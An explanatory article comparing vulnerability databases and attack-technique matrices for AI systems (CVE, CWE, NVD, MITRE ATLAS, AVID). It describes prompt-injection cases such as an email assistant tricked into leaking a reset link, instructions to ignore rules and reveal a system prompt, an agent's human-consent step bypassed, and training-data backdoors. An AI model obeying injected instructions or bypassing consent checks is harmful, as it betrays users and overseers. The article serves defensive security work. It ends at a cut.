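# AI vulnerability databases and attack-technique matrices: what each records, where they overlap and why both are used

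## What is a vulnerability database, and what is an attack-technique matrix?

A vulnerability database is a public list of specific flaws in specific products. An attack-technique matrix is a table of attackers' methods, with a column for each goal. Both come from ordinary computer security. The leading database there is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which dates from 1999 and lists disclosed software flaws. The leading matrix is MITRE ATT&CK, which lists how intruders break into computer networks and move around inside them. Teams that protect AI systems use both, along with newer catalogues that cover only AI. The best known of these are the MITRE ATLAS matrix and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID).

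### The basic terms

A burglary through an unlocked window illustrates the main terms. The *weakness* is the type of mistake, leaving a way in unlocked. The *vulnerability* is one instance of it, such as the unlocked kitchen window of a particular house tonight. An *exploit* is the concrete means of using that vulnerability, such as a flat bar that fits under that window's sash. In computing, it is usually a short program or a specially written input. The burglar's *technique* is his general method, climbing in through unlocked windows, and his *tactic* is the goal the method serves at that stage, getting inside. Once in, he has further goals, such as finding the jewellery and leaving unseen, each with its own techniques. A *mitigation* is anything that makes a technique fail or work less often, such as window locks or a habit of checking the windows before bed. The *incident* is the burglary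 itself, on a particular night and with a particular loss.

Locking the kitchen window removes the vulnerability in that house, but a burglar can still use the same technique, climbing through an unlocked window, on the house next door. A burglar with a copied key can also cause an incident without using a window.

For software, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). Under the same rules, behaviour with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability.

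Suppose a company's staff use a chat assistant that reads their email. The assistant's language model receives an employee's request and the contents of the mailbox as one run of text. An outsider sends an email containing an instruction to find the newest password-reset link and add it to the web address of a picture on the outsider's server. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model follows the instruction as if the employee had written it and includes the picture in the summary. To display the picture, the employee's computer sends a request to the outsider's server, and that request contains the reset link.

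The outsider's main technique is *prompt injection*, in which a language model reads text from an untrusted source as instructions. The picture is a second technique and serves a different tactic, getting data out. The weakness is a design that fails to separate untrusted text from instructions. The vulnerability is narrower: this version of the assistant loads pictures from any address on the internet. The wording of the email is the exploit, a block on outside pictures would be a mitigation, and the theft of the link that morning is the incident. The vendor can fix the picture loading in an update, and a vulnerability database is well suited to recording that sort of flaw. The model's tendency to follow instructions in the mailbox is much harder to fix, and whether it deserves its own record is disputed.

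### The catalogues and who runs them

CVE was created to give each security flaw a single name. In the late 1990s each security tool had its own list of flaws with its own labels, so it was hard to tell whether two tools had found the same thing. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries. MITRE still maintains it, with funding from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the contract nearly ended in 2025 before a last-minute reprieve.

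The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has run the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) since 2005. The NVD imports every record from the CVE List and adds severity scores and product data to many of them, so a flaw's appearance in both does not mean that it was discovered twice independently.

MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a dictionary of weakness types that it started in 2006 and built partly from the flaws already in CVE. "A way in left unlocked" would be a CWE entry, and the unlocked kitchen window would be a CVE entry that refers to it.

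MITRE began ATT&CK, a matrix of attack techniques, in 2013 and published it in 2015. It is meant to give defenders a shared description of what intruders do at each stage of an attack, whichever product they break into. ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, does the same for attacks on AI. Microsoft, MITRE and several partners released the first version in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE has run it as ATLAS since 2021.

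MITRE (2023) describes the two matrices as complementary, and says that ATLAS is based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its faults). In one ATLAS case study, criminals fooled a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million. Other techniques may be based on a demonstration alone, so a technique's inclusion in ATLAS is good evidence that it can work but weaker evidence that criminals use it.

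AVID is the newest of the six, with entries from 2022 onwards. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, develops it as an open catalogue of failures in AI models, datasets and systems. AVID uses "vulnerability" more broadly than CVE does. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* includes unintentional failures that need no attacker, such as demographic bias and poor-quality data. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, a page in its catalogue of AI tools, gives the example of AVID-2022-V001, an entry on gender bias in the widely used language model bert-base-uncased. Two reports support the entry, each measuring the bias in a different setting with different data. CVE could not include this entry because the bias doesn't give anyone access to anything.

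AVID is also far smaller than CVE. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public website. All the vulnerabilities dated from 2022 and 2023, but some reports were from 2025, which they took as a sign that the project was still active, though not continuously.

### Incident databases

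The same review, by researchers at the telecoms company Orange, sorts public sources on AI security by whether they cover vulnerabilities, adversaries or incidents. The main example of an incident source is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. It collects reports after the event and defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, as newspapers and others often describe the same event several times.

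An entry of this kind doesn't require an attacker or a known flaw. Krawczyk and colleagues mention a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-matching system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Each entry records the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed, but may not identify the technical cause. A security team can learn what goes wrong in practice and who is harmed, but often not what to fix.

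Incident databases overlap with the other catalogues. ATLAS contains case studies of real attacks, some of which would also count as incidents. AVID overlaps because it stores failures of whole systems as well as single models. By its own account, it differs from the AI Incident Database in tracing failures to specific models and datasets, in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

### How a CVE identifier comes about

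An outside researcher, a customer or the vendor's own staff might find the picture-loading flaw in the email assistant. To get a CVE identifier for it, the finder goes to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign them within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, research groups or companies that pay rewards for bug reports.

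The CNA whose scope fits best, often the vendor, has the right of first refusal to assign an identifier. A vendor could use that right to keep quiet about its own flaws, so the rules limit the right. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines, or fails to reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a *Root*, an organisation that recruits and supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root finds that a vulnerability exists, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier, again within 72 hours. If the flaw is still secret, the finder can use only the programme's dispute procedure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been a Root for European organisations since November 2025 and had 20 CNAs under it by August 2026.

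A CNA that accepts the report must decide how many vulnerabilities it describes. The main test is whether the vendor could fix one flaw without fixing the other. Two flaws that need separate fixes should get separate identifiers, while a single flaw in code that ten products share gets one identifier. The CNA reserves a number in the form CVE-year-number, then publishes a record under it that describes the flaw and lists the affected products. For some reserved numbers, no such record is published because the CNA rejects the report or the finder withdraws it. A vendor can still contest the flaw after publication, in which case the record is tagged "disputed".

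Until 2016 almost all of this work fell to MITRE, which could not keep up. In October of that year the programme began to require CNAs to publish their own records. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), the number of CNAs rose from 24 in 2016 to 408 in September 2024. The programme published 6,457 records in 2016, all from its central CNAs of last resort, and 28,392 in the first nine months of 2024, 84% of them from other CNAs. Most records are now written by the people closest to the product, who know it best but also have the most reason to play down its flaws.

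A new record usually reaches the NVD within an hour. It then goes through *enrichment*, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes. An analyst reads the references and searches for other public material, picks the CWE type that fits, adds a severity score if the record has none, and lists the affected products in a form that software can match against a company's inventory. A second analyst checks the result.

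NIST tried for years to enrich every CVE record, but stopped on 15 April 2026. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, a backlog from early 2024 remained. NIST (2026) still lists every CVE but now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the federal government uses and a defined class of critical software. It puts off enriching the rest unless a user writes to request it. The NVD record for a flaw in an AI product outside those groups may therefore contain only what the CNA wrote.

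Starks reported over 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, with AI contributing to the rise. Two months later, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the year's total above 100,000. If both numbers count the same thing, the monthly rate roughly doubled over the autumn.

### Two different questions

An administrator uses a vulnerability database to check whether a particular version of a product has a known flaw. Because so many records are added each year, software does most of the checking, by comparing a list of what the company has installed with the products named in the records. A match usually leads to a definite action, such as installing an update. Finding no match doesn't prove that the product is free of flaws, because a flaw may be undiscovered or the software may be unable to match an existing record to the product. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product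 identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records lack a machine-readable identifier.

A security team can use a matrix to work out how someone might attack a particular kind of system. The team needs a description of the system but not its version number. In this case, the assistant reads mail from strangers, can see the whole mailbox, and can display external images. From those facts, the team can pick out the techniques that apply and try them. MITRE recommends ATLAS for this kind of threat assessment and internal red teaming. The result is a list of techniques to test and defend against, any of which may fail against this particular assistant.

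If a company builds an email assistant itself and never releases it, a CVE search will almost certainly find nothing under the assistant's name, because the CVE Program advises CNAs against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available. The libraries inside the assistant may have CVE records, but to assess how the company put them together, its security team has to start from the techniques published in the matrix.

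## What does a single entry in each catalogue contain?

The four catalogues' entries on prompt injection have few fields in common. ATLAS lists the attack under the identifier AML.T0051. CWE has an entry for the design mistake that makes it possible, CVE has records of products with that mistake, and AVID has reports of tests and attacks in which the mistake caused a failure.

### A technique in ATLAS

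MITRE publishes ATLAS as both a website and a data file. In release 2026.07 of the data file (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026), every identifier begins with AML, for adversarial machine learning. The letters after AML show the type of entry, with T for a technique, TA for a tactic, M for a mitigation and CS for a case study. A decimal ending, as in AML.T0051.001, marks a sub-technique, a narrower version of the parent technique.

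AML.T0051 describes an adversary who writes input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. It has three sub-techniques. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types the instructions in as a user of the model. In an *indirect* injection, the model picks up the instructions from other material, such as a website or a database. A *triggered* injection stays inactive in the victim's environment until a user's action or a system event sets it off. The email used to steal a password-reset link from the mail assistant is an indirect injection, and arguably a triggered one too, since nothing happens until the employee asks for a summary.

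MITRE files AML.T0051 under the tactic Execution, which it defines as trying to run malicious code. That definition only loosely fits an instruction in plain English. The description also mentions using prompt injection to gain a first foothold, but the entry isn't linked to the tactic Initial Access. A team that read only the Initial Access column would find a related technique, getting a prompt into the victim's system through a public-facing application, but could miss prompt injection itself.

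Some techniques fall under several tactics because attackers use the same method for different ends. The criminals who defrauded the foreign tax authority fooled a face recognition model to get into the tax system, so MITRE lists that step under Initial Access. Researchers who disguised malware to get it past an AI detector made by the security company Cylance also evaded a model, but MITRE lists their step under Defense Evasion.

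The *platforms* field shows which kinds of system a technique applies to. It has four possible values:

- predictive AI, which covers models that classify or score things, such as spam filters
- generative AI, which covers models that produce text, images or other content
- agentic AI, which covers models that use tools and take actions
- enterprise, which covers the ordinary computers, accounts and staff around the AI

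AML.T0051 is labelled for generative and agentic AI, and its triggered form is labelled for agentic AI only. A bank whose only AI is a fraud-scoring model could skip AML.T0051 and concentrate on the techniques labelled for predictive AI. Phishing has only the enterprise label because it targets people.

If a technique has a counterpart in ATT&CK, its entry usually gives the ATT&CK identifier. For example, *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (AML.T0049) points to T1190. Fourteen of the 16 tactics also have an ATT&CK counterpart. The exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers gaining access to use or query a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on one.

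AML.T0051 has no such link, probably because ATT&CK had no matching technique in July 2026. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October, and its *Updates* (2026) mentions new AI-focused techniques in the Enterprise section. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that prompt injection is one of them. A later release of ATLAS may therefore add the link.

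#### Maturity

The *maturity* field gives the level of evidence behind a technique. MITRE introduced it in version 5.0.0 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is *Feasible* if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is *Demonstrated* if a red team or similar exercise has used it successfully against a realistic AI system, and *Realized* if attackers have used it in a real incident.

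AML.T0051 is rated Realized, but among its sub-techniques only direct injection has that rating. Indirect and triggered injection are rated Demonstrated. A team worried about the mail assistant should look at the rating for indirect injection, because the parent technique's rating overstates the evidence for that kind of attack.

A low rating can also mislead, because criminals may already have used the technique. MITRE added deepfake-assisted phishing (AML.T0052.001) in April 2026 and rated it Feasible, the lowest level. Yet the same entry cites a fraud in which the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million to a fake finance chief. MITRE may have chosen the rating because the victims were people and not AI systems, or it may not have updated the rating.

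#### Mitigations and case studies

Each mitigation in ATLAS has its own entry, where MITRE links it to the techniques it works against and explains in a sentence how it helps with each. One mitigation for AML.T0051 is to validate the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools and data sources (AML.M0033). MITRE recommends doing this outside the agent, which makes sense because an agent that has already accepted a malicious instruction can't be relied on to check its own output. For the mail assistant, a filter could remove external images from a summary before the employee sees it.

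Another mitigation is a standing AI red team (AML.M0035), which MITRE added on 21 July 2026. To test for prompt injection, the team would plant harmless instructions in documents, messages, websites and image metadata, then watch how the system responds. These measures make an attack harder or reveal where it works, but they don't fix the problem, and ATLAS has no field for a fixed version.

A case study has a type, an actor, a target and a date. The type is *Exercise* if researchers staged the attack and *Incident* if it happened outside a test. MITRE then breaks the attack into numbered steps and gives each one a technique and a tactic. The tax fraud has eight steps:

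1. The criminals bought identity data and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market.
2. They registered accounts in the tax system under the victims' names.
3. They bought customised low-end mobile phones.
4. They obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app.
5. They obtained software that turns a still photograph into a video with blinking eyes.
6. They used the virtual camera to show the video to the face recognition service.
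7. The service accepted the video as the real person.
8. They sent invoices to supposed clients.

Only steps 6 and 7 involve the tax system's AI model. A defender could also have stopped this fraud at other points, for instance by checking new accounts more closely.

#### How large ATLAS is

Release 2026.07 contains about half as many techniques again as version 5.0.0 did ten months earlier.

| | Version 5.0.0 (September 2025) | Release 2026.07 |
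|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | probably 57 or more |

The figure for case studies comes from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (August 2026), an explainer by the security training organisation EC-Council, which lists 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE added two mitigations in the last eleven days of July, so EC-Council probably counted an earlier release. The technique numbers run up to AML.T0115 but have gaps, so the highest number does not show how many techniques there are.

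Much of the new material came from outside MITRE. In September 2025, the security company Zenity helped develop techniques for attacks on AI agents, and a user submitted a case study for the same update. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says that Secure AI, a joint project with industry, contributed more techniques, mitigations and case studies, and a filter that sorts techniques by maturity.

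### A weakness type in CWE

The CWE entry on prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Neutralising input means making it harmless before a program uses it. A product has this weakness when it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

CWE arranges weakness types in a hierarchy, and the *abstraction* field gives an entry's level. CWE-1427 is a Base weakness, which means it is specific enough to identify the root cause of a flaw. Its parent is CWE-77, command injection, in which a program passes outside text to a command interpreter without removing the characters that the interpreter treats as commands.

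Prompt injection resembles command injection, but a programmer can usually prevent command injection by removing or escaping dangerous characters, and prompts have no fixed set of these. According to CWE, a model often cannot recognise malicious language because its designers built it to treat all instructions as legitimate. The word "neutralization" in the entry's title therefore suggests a more complete remedy than developers have.

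Other fields cover how the mistake arises and how to find it. Developers can introduce it when they design the product, write the code, train the model, configure the system or connect the model to other software. CWE's recommended way to detect it is to try known injection attacks and adapt them to the system being tested. A design review can help, but works best alongside such tests. The ATLAS entries on prompt injection and jailbreaks are one source of known attacks.

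The history field shows how slowly a new type can be added. One contributor proposed an entry on prompt injection in March 2023 and another in August. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the main submission in June 2024, and CWE's working group on AI commented on it that September. The entry was added in CWE version 4.16. MITRE last changed it on 28 October 2026, for version 5.0, and still lists it as "Incomplete". CWE also has a separate view that gathers its AI-related types.

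#### The mapping advice

A CNA that publishes a CVE record should choose the CWE type that matches the root cause, and each CWE entry has advice on when to use it. CNAs may use CWE-1427, but the advice asks them to check that the mistake really lies in how the product builds its prompts. CWE warns that another type may fit better if the main concern is one of these:

- someone put sensitive information into a prompt by accident
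- the product built a prompt from a third-party source that it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection
- the attack is a jailbreak

This makes the mail assistant's flaw hard to classify. The assistant reads email from strangers, so a CNA could decide that the root cause is misplaced trust in the source and choose a different type. However, the description of CWE-1427 includes outside material, such as Wikipedia pages, among the data that may carry malicious instructions. Two CNAs could reasonably map the same flaw differently, and a search for CWE-1427 would then find only one of the records.

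By early December 2026, 32 CVE records referred to CWE-1427, compared with more than 100,000 CVEs that year. At least one of the 32 does so by mistake. CVE-2026-124158 is a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i that lets a logged-in user gain administrator rights through a carelessly specified call to a software library, and it involves no language model. IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers programs that search for files in places an attacker can control, and typed an extra digit. Counts of AI flaws based on CWE numbers will include errors like this.

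### A record in CVE and the NVD

CVE-2026-136267, one of the records that refer to CWE's entry, describes a flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted service for writing software with AI agents. Amazon, which is a CNA for its own products, reserved the number on 24 November 2026 and published the record the next day.

The description gives the conditions for an attack and its result. An outsider without an account could prepare content that an agent would repeat back to the user. Kiro Web mishandled the mixture of data and markup in that reply, which let the outsider run commands in the user's development environment. The attack worked with agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon, not the developers of those models, issued the record, which lists only Kiro Web as affected.

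The *affected* field contains the vendor, the product and the range of versions with the flaw. Kiro Web is an online service, so Amazon used dates instead of version numbers, from 18 May to 30 October 2026. The record contains a small contradiction, because the flaw affects versions "before" 30 October according to the description, but the version range includes that day.

Amazon mapped the flaw to two weakness types, CWE-1427 and CWE-78 (operating system command injection), because the attack passes through a language model before reaching an ordinary command line. In the record's field for the method of attack, Amazon listed two general entries on command injection from CAPEC, an older MITRE list of attack patterns. The record does not link to ATLAS.

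#### The severity score

Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the score is the sum of two parts, exploitability (how easy the attack is) and impact (how much harm it does), rounded up to one decimal place. Each judgement has a fixed weight. Amazon judged that an attacker could reach Kiro Web over a network (0.85), that the attack was not complex (0.77) and that it needed no account (0.85), but that the victim had to do something (0.62):

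exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

Amazon also judged that a successful attack would do serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each has a weight of 0.56, and for harm that stays within the flawed component the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, or "high".

CVE-2026-126767, by comparison, is a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from the company OpsTree that includes a chat assistant. A logged-in user can tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. The attacker needs an account (0.62) but no action by anybody else (0.85), so the exploitability is again 2.84. The impact is much lower, at 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41, because the attack causes only a small loss of confidentiality (0.22) and no other damage. The total score is 4.3,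 or "medium".

Both records also have a score under CVSS 4.0, which calculates scores differently. Kiro Web's score falls from 8.8 to 7.5 and REMS's rises from 4.3 to 5.3, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 4.0 has a separate field for conditions that the attacker can't control. Amazon marked such conditions as present, probably because the attack depends on the model that the victim's agent runs. Neither version has a field for how often an attack succeeds, although a language model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

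#### References and the fix

For Kiro Web, the reference is Amazon's own security bulletin. Amazon fixed the service itself, and the description ends with a note that customers need to do nothing. For software they install, customers would normally look for the first version without the flaw and update to it.

The REMS record offers no such help. The researcher Neel Saurabh Kotnis found the flaw, which became public on 20 September 2026. The security company VulnCheck, acting as the CNA, published the record 52 days later. The record lists every version up to 1.0.0 as affected and mentions no fixed version. It links to Kotnis's account of the attack, a VulnCheck advisory and OpsTree's product page, but not to any advisory or patch from OpsTree. An administrator can learn from it that REMS has the flaw and how to exploit it, but would have to work out a defence alone.

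CISA adds a short assessment to many CVE records. It added one to the Kiro Web record 80 minutes after publication. CISA knew of no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack but would gain total control of the affected component if it succeeded. For REMS, it noted that a working demonstration exists and rated the technical impact as partial.

When the NVD imports a record, its analysts can add missing details, such as the product's name in CPE, the standard format that scanners read. Amazon's record for Kiro Web needed few additions. VulnCheck supplied no CPE name for REMS, so a scanner may not warn a company that uses it. The analysts may not add the name, because REMS probably falls outside the priorities that NIST set in April 2026.

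### A report and a vulnerability in AVID

AVID has two kinds of record. A *report* documents one piece of evidence, such as a single test of a single model, and has an R in its identifier. A *vulnerability* has a V and describes a more general failure evidenced by one or more reports, as in the entry on gender bias, AVID-2022-V001. CVE has no separate record for evidence, so a CNA would link to the evidence in the entry's references.

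AVID classifies records in two ways, which its *Taxonomy Library* calls views. The *effect view* shows auditors what sort of harm to expect. It has three domains (security, ethics and performance), each with its own categories and subcategories. The *lifecycle view* shows developers at which stage of their work a risk arises. It has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

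Any record can appear in both views. An auditor would file gender bias in a language model under ethics, while a developer who traced the bias to the training text might file it under data preparation. CVSS has no equivalent of the ethics domain, since it measures impact only as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

#### The 2026 rebuild

Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the database narrowed its scope in 2026 from all machine-learning models and systems to general-purpose AI only. That category includes open-weight generative models, closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers' tools and libraries, and finished applications and agents. Older entries remain as legacy records.

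The rebuild added 277 reports. Krawczyk and colleagues had found only 10 on the public website, so nearly all of AVID's reports are now new ones. Majumdar lists four sources for them:

- CVEs in the general-purpose AI supply chain, which AVID took from digests by the security firm Mileva
- test results from garak and Inspect AI, two open-source tools for testing language models, and from jailbreak scans by 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI
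- published CVEs for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent
- failures reported by Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard

Two of these sources consist of CVEs, so AVID's growth comes partly from flaws that already had a public record. Several of Majumdar's examples are also familiar kinds of software flaw. AVID-2026-R0004 describes a way to bypass the access checks in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. AVID-2026-R0018 is closer to the Kiro Web case, since a prompt injection in the application GPT Academic lets an attacker run code. Majumdar defends the new focus by arguing that many of the most consequential failures now happen in whole systems. AVID also offers tools that import records from other catalogues and map them to several classification schemes.

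All 277 entries are reports. AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because, as Majumdar explains, the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. A vulnerability entry gathers the evidence for one failure in one place. Without new vulnerability entries, a reader who finds five reports of similar jailbreaks has to decide whether they describe five flaws or one. CVE counts flaws separately if they can be fixed separately, but that test is hard to apply to a model's behaviour.

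#### Failures without an attacker

AVID's definition is broad enough to include unintentional failures, such as models that react strongly to small changes in their input. ATLAS can't record such failures on their own, because an ATLAS technique is by definition something an adversary does.

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and MITRE ATLAS and AVID cover this problem differently. ATLAS has one technique for adversaries who look for these invented names (AML.T0062) and another for those who publish something harmful under one of them (AML.T0060). If a programmer only loses time on a package that nobody has published, there is no adversary, so ATLAS has nothing to record. An AVID report could record how often the model makes the mistake, whether or not anyone exploits it.

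The narrower scope excludes some of these failures. Suppose a bank finds that its loan-scoring model rejects women more often than men with the same finances. The old AVID would have accepted a report on this, but the new one probably wouldn't, because it covers only general-purpose AI. ATLAS covers predictive models, but only attacks on them, and CVE requires an effect on security. If the model harmed actual applicants, the AI Incident Database could record the case.

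### The entries side by side

| Catalogue | What one entry records | Tied to a version? | Needs an attacker? | Has a fix? | Grows through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A method of attack | No | Yes | No, only mitigations | Research, incidents and outside contributions that MITRE edits |
| CWE | A type of mistake | No | Someone must be able to exploit it | No, only general advice | Proposals from researchers and revisions by MITRE |
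| CVE | A flaw in a product | Yes, or to a range of dates | Someone must be able to exploit it, but no attack need have happened | Often, but not always | Records published by CNAs |
| NVD | A CVE record, sometimes with added scores and product names | Yes | As in CVE | As in CVE | Automatic import from CVE |
| AVID report | One piece of evidence of a failure | To a named model, dataset or system, not always to a version | No | Sometimes, mainly when it repeats a CVE | Imported CVEs, automated tests and submissions |
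| AVID vulnerability | A general failure supported by reports | As for reports | No | Not as a rule | No new entries since the 2026 rebuild |

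## Which flaws in an AI model get a vulnerability record?

Researchers have published many working attacks on AI models, but few of the flaws behind them have CVE records. To qualify for one, a flaw must come from a weakness in a product and let someone harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Flaws in the software built around a model often meet that test. People disagree about whether flaws in the model itself can, because many attacks exploit a model that is working as its developer trained it to.

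### What the CVE rules allow

Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the type of technology, and the examples include artificial intelligence and cloud services. A CNA therefore can't reject a report just because the flaw is in a neural network.

It can still argue that the behaviour has no effect on security. It can also use the rule on *detection bypass*, which means getting something past a filter or scanner. A bypass should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product is explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. Many attacks on AI are close to detection bypass, since a spam filter is a detector and a chatbot's tendency to refuse certain requests is loosely one too.

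CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign identifiers to flaws whether or not a fix exists. This matters for AI because developers can often reduce a problem but not remove it.

The second, broader part of the definition of a vulnerability covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A developer's ban on instructions for making weapons might be such a policy, and a jailbreak that produced those instructions would then qualify as a vulnerability. Many developers would call the ban a safety policy instead, and a CNA has to decide for itself which kind of policy it is.

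If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the problem under one name. CNAs should also accept a supplier's finding that its own product has a vulnerability. So a developer that wanted CVE records for flaws in its models could probably publish them.

### Seven flaws and the CVE test

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text that the developer didn't want it to write. The text may be dangerous, but the attacker has not reached another person's data or stopped the service for anyone else, so a plain jailbreak is unlikely to qualify for a CVE record. A jailbreak is more likely to qualify if it leads to more than unwanted text. Suppose a shop uses a vendor's customer-support agent, which can issue refunds but is meant to require a receipt. A jailbreak that gets a refund without one harms the integrity of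 the shop's accounts. The CVE record would name the support agent, and the fix would probably be a receipt check that the model can't skip.

Prompt injection qualifies more easily because it usually harms someone other than the person typing. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). The record lists the first safe version in each of three release series, so administrators know which one to install.

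GCVE also lists CVE-2026-78379, from August 2026, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. One of these tools runs Python code for an AI agent after asking a human for consent. A crafted prompt could send the request through a second tool, meant for running batches, with a setting that turned off the consent step. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5, which presumably blocks this bypass but leaves the underlying model as open to injected instructions as before.

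An *adversarial example* is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model classify it wrongly. The CWE type for this flaw, CWE-1039, covers automated recognition that doesn't handle such changes properly. Cisco reports that CWE revised it in version 4.15 as a weakness related to AI. A CNA can therefore classify the flaw, but the rule on detection bypass weighs against giving it a record whenever the model is a filter.

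At least one such record exists, CVE-2019-20634. It covers a flaw in Proofpoint's Email Protection, a product that uses machine learning to filter email. The product wrote its scores into the hidden headers of the emails it processed. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and trained their own copy of the filter on them. By studying the copy, they could learn which words improved a score and write emails that the real filter was more likely to let through.

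Under the present rules, a CNA might reject the Proofpoint report as a detection bypass. But the product also revealed its scores to people who could use them against it, which is a more ordinary flaw. Proofpoint could remove the scores from the headers without retraining the model. The case is a useful precedent for products that reveal too much about their models, but a weaker one for evasion alone.

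In *model extraction*, an attacker steals a model by sending it many queries and either training a copy on the replies, as Pearce and Landers did, or working out some of the original weights. This harms confidentiality if the weights are secret, but not if the model is open-weight and anyone can download them. A CNA could reasonably issue a record for a service that exposes detailed scores by mistake, but a record would be harder to justify for a service that simply answers a lot of questions.

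Training-data leakage exposes information that belongs to the people in the data. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, which is called *membership inference*, or get the model to repeat the record itself. A model that repeats a patient's medical notes has harmed confidentiality in the ordinary sense. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on whether memorising data counts as a weakness in the product or as something all models do.

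Poisoned weights are closer to what CVE already records. An attacker adds malicious samples to the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. Users can identify and delete the resulting model file. If someone modifies a product to make it malicious, the rules let a CNA treat it as a vulnerability but don't require it to. A CNA must not assign an identifier to general-purpose malicious code, so a model that its author built to be malicious might not qualify. Model files that run code when a program loads them are a separate problem in the AI supply chain.

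A hallucination, in which a model states something false, normally has no attacker and no effect on security. It therefore fails the CVE test even if it causes harm, for example by telling someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

| Flaw | CVE record | AVID report | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Unlikely for a model, possible for an application | Exists, from jailbreak scans | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) |
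| Prompt injection | Exists for applications | Exists, such as AVID-2026-R0018 | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |
| Adversarial example | Rare, such as CVE-2019-20634 | Possible for general-purpose AI; an older vulnerability entry, AVID-2023-V004, covers a bypassed malware detector | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) and Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Model extraction | Possible for a service that reveals too much | Possible | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) |
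| Training-data leakage | Possible but disputed | Possible | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) and LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
| Poisoned weights | Allowed, at the CNA's discretion | Possible | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
| Hallucination | No | Possible | Only for attackers who exploit one (AML.T0060 and AML.T0062) |

ATLAS covers all seven in some form because a technique needs neither a responsible vendor nor a fix. AVID could accept most of them under its broad definition of a vulnerability, provided the system is general-purpose AI.

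### The case for keeping CVEs out of models

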